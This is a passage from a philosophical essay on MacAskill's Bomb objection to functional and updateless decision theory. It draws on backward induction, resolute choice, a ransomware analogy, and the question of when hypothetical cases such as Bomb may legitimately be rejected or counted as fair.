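| 1. Ann | Ann $1, Bob $0 | Bob moves |
| 2. Bob | Ann $0, Bob $2 | Ann moves again |
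| 3. Ann | Ann $3, Bob $1 | Ann $2, Bob $4 |

At the last move, Ann would stop, because $3 is more than $2. Bob would therefore stop at the move before, to get $2 instead of $1, so Ann should stop at once and take her $1. Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind in 1995. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), the theorem covers a natural class of games in which the players can see every earlier move. The players reach the backward induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

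Yet Ann stops only because of what she thinks Bob would do if she continued, and on this account a rational Ann would never continue. Ken Binmore, who criticised Aumann's argument in *A note on backward induction* (1996), doubts that Bob would have reason to keep treating her as rational if she did. If Bob then thinks there is a chance *w* that she will also continue at the last move, continuing is worth 4*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 3*w* dollars to him, which is more than $2 if *w* is above one third. If Ann can foresee that he will think this way, her seemingly irrational first move is a good one, because Bob will continue too and she can then stop with $3.

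Robert Stalnaker's *Belief revision in games* (1998) gives a more general account, in which whether a choice is rational depends on the players' initial beliefs and their policies for revising them after surprising information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that there is "no special concept of rationality" for choices whose outcomes depend on other people. Other people's acts are uncertain facts like any others, so Bob may treat Ann's strange move as evidence about what she will do next. He should stop if he thinks her hand slipped, but perhaps continue if he thinks she likes to gamble.

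Joseph Halpern's *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (2001) traces the difference between Aumann's and Stalnaker's results to their different interpretations of what a player would do if the game reached a certain point, so both results can be true. *Keep "hoping" for rationality* (2009), by Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper, recovers backward induction with a model in which players can consistently keep believing that an opponent will be rational from now on, even after seeing her make an irrational move. Selten's trembles have a similar effect, because a player who slips once is no more likely to slip again.

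A person who is certain she would take Left, but finds a bomb placed by a supposedly infallible predictor, is in much the same position as Bob. The story doesn't include a policy for revising her beliefs, so readers can supply different ones without contradicting it.

### The predictor as a player

Demski connects this debate to UDT by representing a decision problem as a one-player game tree. UDT then means choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility from the start, without the further requirement of subgame perfection, that the strategy also be optimal from each later point. On Demski's reading, CDT's advice in the Bomb case comes from adding this requirement.

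In an ordinary tree with one player, this demand would make little difference. If the player can choose separately at each point and remembers what she has done, a strategy that is best from the start is also best from every point she has some chance of reaching. In Bomb, however, her choice is linked to the predictor's forecast. We can draw the tree so that a single decision settles both the simulated choice and the real one, but then the real choice no longer begins a subgame. Alternatively, we can treat the predictor as another player.

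In July 2026, a supporter of FDT developed the latter idea by comparing the predictor to a ransomware gang that can lock a company's data and demand money. If the gang predicts that the company would pay, it attacks and leaves a note. If it predicts that the company would refuse, it doesn't attack, because a failed attack wastes effort and attracts the police. The attack corresponds to the bomb, paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left. A company that would refuse is almost never attacked, but it suffers badly if the gang misjudges it. The supporter argues that a good policy carries the risk of this loss, and that players of ordinary games accept such risks all the time.

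The comparison makes taking Left easier to understand, but applying subgame perfection to it leads to the opposite advice. Suppose the ransom is $100,000, the data are worth $1 million, and a failed attack costs the gang $20,000. Once the gang has attacked, the company saves $900,000 by paying, so a plan to refuse fails in the same way as Ann's price war. The gang foresees this and attacks. If the gang instead forecasts the company's actual policy with error rate ε, and spares a paying company only by mistake, the expected costs are:

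- refuse: ε × $1,000,000
- pay: (1 − ε) × $100,000

Refusing is then the better policy if ε is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Calling Bomb a game doesn't settle which of these calculations should guide a company already under attack. The supporter admits this, and doubts that the meaning of "rational" determines whether to judge the policy or the case in which it goes wrong. A real company may also refuse to discourage other gangs, a motive that MacAskill's last person in the universe doesn't have.

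### Must a plan be optimal at every point?

Ann could also make her threat credible by changing the payoffs. Suppose she signs a contract to pay a $4 million penalty if she shares the market. If Bob entered, she would end up with −$2 million by sharing and −$1 million by fighting, so fighting would now be optimal. Bob therefore stays out, and she never pays the penalty.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defends people who don't need such contracts. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts which plans she would abandon later and picks the best of the others, perhaps after paying to bind herself. A "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it. If a lawyer charges $500,000 for Ann's contract, a sophisticated Ann ends up with $4.5 million. A resolute Ann keeps the full $5 million, if Bob can tell that she is resolute.

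To defend resoluteness, McClennen rejects the principle that an agent should treat the rest of a problem as if it were a new problem starting now. Subgame perfection relies on this principle when it requires Ann to share after Bob has entered. CDT relies on it too when it treats the person in front of the bomb as though she simply had to choose between burning to death and paying $100. McClennen argues on practical grounds that people who can keep to a plan don't have to spend resources on binding themselves to it.

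But if Bob enters anyway, the plan has failed to keep him out, and fighting would cost Ann $3 million compared with sharing. The dispute over whether she should still fight is the same as the one about Joe and his pill.

UDT also requires more than McClennen does. A resolute chooser carries out a plan she actually made, but the agent in counterfactual mugging had never heard of the predictor's offer and must act on a plan she *would* have made. So someone who accepts resolute choice might still refuse to pay the $100.

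Game theory gives critics of FDT a precedent for rejecting a plan because of what it prescribes in a situation that never arises. But it isn't neutral support for taking Right, because subgame perfection rests on the principle that both McClennen and followers of UDT reject.

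## When is it legitimate to reject a hypothetical case?

Game theorists argue about what Ann should do if Bob enters the market, even when her plan ensures that he stays out. But readers of a case like Bomb often decline to say what the agent should do. They object that the story contradicts itself, that it leaves out something the answer depends on, that nobody could rationally believe it, that we can't trust our intuitions about it, or that it would almost never happen. A contradiction or a gap can defeat a counterexample, at least until someone repairs the story. The objections about belief and intuition usually only weaken it. Rarity alone doesn't weaken a counterexample if the theory's supporters say the theory holds in every case.

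In *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* (2012), the LessWrong user TimS argues that people who challenge the premises of a case are changing the subject. His example comes from criminal law. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside and throws salt over his shoulder, sincerely believing that this will protect everyone in the house. Charlie dies. Under the American Model Penal Code, someone causes a death knowingly only if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it, so Bob did not knowingly kill Charlie. The example is about what "knowingly" means. Objecting that no jury would believe Bob changes the subject to how a court finds out what someone believed. TimS later added that people may change the subject if they notice that they are doing so and can justify it.

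One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* considers taking neither box in Bomb, or disarming the bomb. This changes the subject in TimS's sense. According to *A note on hypotheticals* (2009), a solution to an imagined case is useful only if it also solves the original problem. MacAskill's original problem is which theory of rational choice is correct, and disarming the bomb doesn't help answer that.

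Sometimes people seem to reject a case when they actually disagree about what is being asked. A commenter under *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* suggests asking more explicit questions. In the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant picks one of three doors and may switch after the host opens another, one can ask whether switching improves her chance of winning the car. For Newcomb's problem, the commenter suggests asking which choice maximises expected monetary gain. This rewording doesn't help, because EDT and CDT calculate expected gain differently, and each still recommends the same choice as before.

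### Contradictions and gaps

A self-contradictory description can't be a counterexample, since nobody could be in the situation it describes. In Bomb, this objection works only against a version with an infallible predictor, because any chance of error removes the contradiction.

People also call some consistent cases impossible. *Experiment THIS!*, an essay on libertarianism.org, quotes Derek Parfit's distinction between "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, and merely technically impossible ones. Perhaps nobody could build a predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion times, but such a predictor is still consistent. MacAskill's argument doesn't need one that accurate anyway. If burning is as bad as losing $10 million, FDT recommends Left even when the predictor errs once in a million times.

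Missing details are a better reason to withhold judgment about a case. In the comments under *Hypothetical situations are not meant to exist* (2015), a commenter complains that some cases are like asking how much energy it would take to get to 1983. According to a separate comment, asking someone to clarify an unspecified case isn't fighting the hypothetical. MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated person sees a bomb, and FDT's advice depends on that detail. FDT's defenders were therefore right that his original story didn't yet refute them. Bomb\* supplies the missing detail, so they can't give the same reply to it.

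An objector can generally test whether a gap in a hypothetical case matters by filling it in the way that least suits her objection. LessWrong's entry *Least convenient possible world* recommends considering an idea in a world where every circumstance works against one's objections, to reduce the risk that they are rationalisations. Suppose someone says that a doctor may not kill a healthy traveller and give his organs to ten patients, because the patients' bodies would reject the organs. We can ask her to imagine that the transplants would succeed. If she still says the doctor may not kill him, she had a reason other than organ rejection.

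One reader of MacAskill's story argues that we can learn nothing from the predictor's note, because we can't ask her what she meant by it, and that we should therefore take Left. Someone else suggests replacing the note with glass windows in the boxes. If the first reader would still take Left when he could see the bomb, his choice doesn't depend on his doubts about the note. If he would take Right, he agrees with MacAskill about the case that matters. The first reader replies that the windows make it a completely different problem, and he declines to analyse it.

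### Doubting the story about the predictor

Another of MacAskill's readers thinks that someone who finds the bomb has probably been misinformed about the predictor. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose she is certain that she would take Left. Before looking, she gives a chance of one in a billion that the story about the predictor is false, in which case someone has put a bomb in Left whatever she would do. A bomb can then appear in two ways:

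- the story is false: 10⁻⁹
- the story is true and the predictor made an error: about 10⁻²⁴

When she sees the bomb, the odds are about 10¹⁵ to 1 that the story is false. Even if a false story led to a bomb only one time in a thousand, the odds would still be 10¹² to 1.

The reader concludes that she should take Right. This seems sensible, since a bomb that someone planted regardless has nothing to do with how she decides. But a follower of UDT goes by the prior, and has to weigh this possibility against the $100 that her policy saves if the story is true. Let *h* be her initial chance that the story is false, and let burning again be as bad as losing $10 million:

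| *h* | Expected cost of the Left policy | Expected cost of the Right policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $0.01 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 |

If the agent starts with a one-in-a-billion doubt about the predictor's story, UDT still recommends Left, even though seeing the bomb has convinced her that the story is false. This is worse for the theory's defenders than the original case, because she now dies for a link she no longer believes in. If her initial doubt is one in a thousand, UDT recommends Right. Most people would have at least that much doubt about a stranger said to be nearly infallible, so UDT would recommend that they pay the $100.

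A critic can reply that the case stipulates what the agent believes. MacAskill gives the failure rate as a fact of the problem, and in his view the agent is certain of all her evidence. If her evidence includes the story about the predictor, *h* is zero and the conflict returns. Her certainty would be absurd, but so was Bob's belief about salt, and we could still ask what followed from that.

It is harder to say how anyone could acquire this belief. A predictor who made one forecast every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ years to make a trillion trillion of them, which is more than two million times the age of the universe, so no track record could establish the failure rate. She would have to infer it from how the predictor works, and she could be wrong about that too.

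Such stipulations make our judgements less reliable because readers may fail to accept them. A commenter under *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* describes a moral quiz in which he had to be certain that he could save five children from a fire by stabbing a fireman and pulling him off his ladder, so that the children could land on his body. He doubted that he could be even 1 per cent confident of such a plan. If he answers that stabbing the fireman is wrong, his answer may just reflect that doubt. Similarly, a reader who takes Right may be responding to a small *h* that she hasn't managed to remove.

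Doubt alone doesn't tell anyone what to do, however, because it can favour either option. In a discussion of the trolley problem, where someone can divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, another commenter points out that the people on either track might be lifelike mannequins. In Bomb, suspecting that the bomb is a dummy favours Left, while suspecting that the predictor is a fraud favours Right. We can avoid most of these doubts with a more believable case, in which the predictor is wrong fairly often and nobody finds the loss terrifying.

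### A slow death against $100

The reader of MacAskill's essay who proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine also suggested a higher error rate. Let the predictor be wrong one time in 100 about how people would respond to the fine. Taking Right still costs $100, and everyone takes Left when it is empty. For 100 people with each policy, the expected results are:

| | Would take Left | Would take Right |
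|---|---|---|
| People who find a fine in Left | 1 | 99 |
| Average cost among all 100 | $10 | $99 |
| Cost to someone who finds the fine | $1,000 | $100 |

The Left policy saves $89 on average, though a person who takes Left with the fine in view loses $900 more than she had to. FDT recommends Left as long as the predictor errs less than one time in eleven. The case doesn't require a nearly infallible predictor, and the costly situation is only moderately rare. If the agents were computer programs, an experimenter could set up the case by running each program beforehand to see what it would choose.

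Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, accepting an avoidable $900 loss is irrational for the same reason as choosing to burn to death, so the fine is a fairer test of the principle than the bomb. Someone who was appalled by the death but finds accepting the $900 loss merely stubborn, or even reasonable, should be less confident that the original story refutes FDT. The change doesn't weaken the case against FDT for people who find both choices equally irrational.

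A large loss may make a mistake easier to see, but it also triggers strong habits. Avoiding visible bombs is an excellent habit because, in ordinary life, how we would react to a bomb has no effect on whether there is one. FDT also recommends avoiding the bomb when its presence doesn't depend on our choice. The reaction to MacAskill's story may come from applying this habit in the one kind of case where FDT recommends against it.

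The philosopher R. M. Hare developed a general version of this suspicion in ethics. According to the profile *Richard Hare* on utilitarianism.net, he distinguished two levels of moral thinking. The intuitive level supplies principles for daily life, such as not stealing. When people's intuitions conflict, they must move to the critical level. Thomas Nagel explains in his London Review of Books review of Hare's *Moral Thinking* that Hare uses no intuitions at the critical level and tries to derive the rules from the logic of moral concepts alone. Someone who took the same approach to rational choice would give no weight to the horror of taking Left.

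But this approach would also deprive FDT's defenders of much of their support. Many people feel that they ought to pay the driver who rescued them, or to keep a resolution after it has stopped being useful. In ordinary life other people notice whether we do such things, and we usually have to deal with them again. If habit explains away our horror at the bomb, it can explain away these feelings too. The suspicion therefore weakens the intuitive evidence on both sides, and nobody can fairly use it only against the cases they dislike.

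### Does a rare case count?

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39. For *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If someone says that the formula always gives a prime, this one case proves the claim false, even if hardly anyone will try 40. If she only recommends the formula as a quick way to find some primes, the exception matters little.

The same holds for theories of how to act. When asked on the website AskPhilosophers whether a rigorous ethics must account for scenarios that will almost certainly never occur, Pogge (2007) answered that this depends on what one takes morality to be, since some philosophers take it to be a timeless system of norms. On that view, a bizarre case counts as much as an ordinary one. MacAskill uses chess to draw a related distinction. Checkmate is the standard for who has won, while "rooks are worth more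 than bishops" is advice for playing well. A single won game that didn't fit a proposed definition of winning would refute the definition, but a position in which the bishop is worth more doesn't refute the advice.

In passages that MacAskill quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to judge decision theories by "how much utility they tend to achieve in practice", but they also say that a follower of FDT has the best predisposition for "whatever fair dilemma she encounters". Bomb has almost no bearing on how well people do in practice, but it is highly relevant to the second, broader claim if it is a fair dilemma.

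Retreating to the practical claim weakens the case for FDT. MacAskill points out that nobody could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, and that working through every possible act and state of the world would take years. People do much better with rough rules of thumb. If success in practice is the test, a collection of such rules will beat FDT and its rivals. A defender who wants FDT to compete with CDT as an account of rational choice therefore needs the broader claim, and she can't dismiss Bomb because it is rare. She has to say that taking Left is right even there. Followers of UDT do say this, and they use the probability in their argument for Left rather than as a reason to reject the case.

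### Which problems are fair?

Every decision theory needs some protection from hypothetical cases designed to punish its followers. A commenter under *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* notes that any decision theory fails against a powerful being who punishes people for following it. The same commenter warns that the least convenient possible world, taken literally, is inconvenient for every theory, so this test needs a limit.

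Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. MacAskill objects that they can't define this class precisely, as they admit in a footnote, and that they don't explain why it is interesting.

The objection is a good one, because much depends on what "behaviour" covers. If it covers only what an agent actually does, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem is unfair, because an agent who finds box B empty has lost the million because of what she would have done if it had been full. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares count this problem among FDT's successes, so behaviour has to include what an agent would do in situations she never meets. Counterfactual mugging is then fair as well, since the predictor's payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

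What counts as the dilemma "at hand" also depends on how we describe the case. A being who pays people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem seems to reward behaviour in a different dilemma, which would make his offer unfair. But if we describe a single dilemma in which an agent might meet either him or Newcomb's predictor, both respond to her behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

Demski's one-player game trees meet the demand for a definition of fairness, at least for problems that fit into a tree. The payoffs in such a tree depend on the moves, so it can't describe a being who punishes people for the theory they believe. Demski concludes that a separate definition of fairness is unnecessary in this setting. But Bomb fits into a tree. Its predictor responds only to what the person would do, apart from occasional mistakes, and the person can have accurate beliefs about how often those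 occur. Newcomb's predictor also makes mistakes in the usual version. Restricting the claim to fair problems therefore excludes a world where FDT's followers are burned at the stake, but it doesn't exclude Bomb.

Even if everyone agreed which problems were fair, MacAskill could still object that each theory does best in them by its own measure.

### How people get into the story

Demski knows that giving a case almost no weight can look like an unprincipled way of rejecting it. In a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he therefore proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it. He calls this the "construction" and judges agents by how well they deal with the whole construction.

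The rule combines a demand for information with a method of scoring. The demand for information is reasonable because FDT's advice depends on how the bomb came to be in the box. It also helps us identify stories that can't be true of some agents, because we can't construct those stories with those agents in them.

Bomb has trouble meeting the "predictably" requirement. An organiser who uses MacAskill's predictor would have to send about a trillion trillion people who would take Left into the room before expecting one of them to find a bomb. To put such people in front of a bomb reliably, he would have to plant it regardless of what they would do. FDT would then recommend Right, so the case would no longer be a counterexample. A critic can answer that sending that many people through is a perfectly clear way to construct the case, and that she is asking about the one person who finds the bomb.

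Under Demski's scoring method, she would have to average over everyone who enters, but she can supply the construction without accepting that method. A surgeon may want to know how her patient came to be in a train crash, but she still has to treat his injuries, not the average passenger's. Demski argues that Leonard Savage's standard framework for decision theory supports him. In that framework, one lists the possible states of the world, the available acts and the outcome of each act in each state. According to Demski, one can either list only the certain choice between the bomb and the $100, which leaves out the predictor, or include the prior, in which case Left comes out ahead. But the framework doesn't determine which list to make. MacAskill would choose the shorter one because he thinks the history of the boxes no longer matters.

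Bentham's Bulldog's story about the leg satisfies even the strictest reading of the rule, because its predictor creates the harmful situation for 999 of every 1,000 people who would cut. A critic who objects to cutting has therefore supplied the required construction, though cutting still does better on Demski's average if those people value waking enough.
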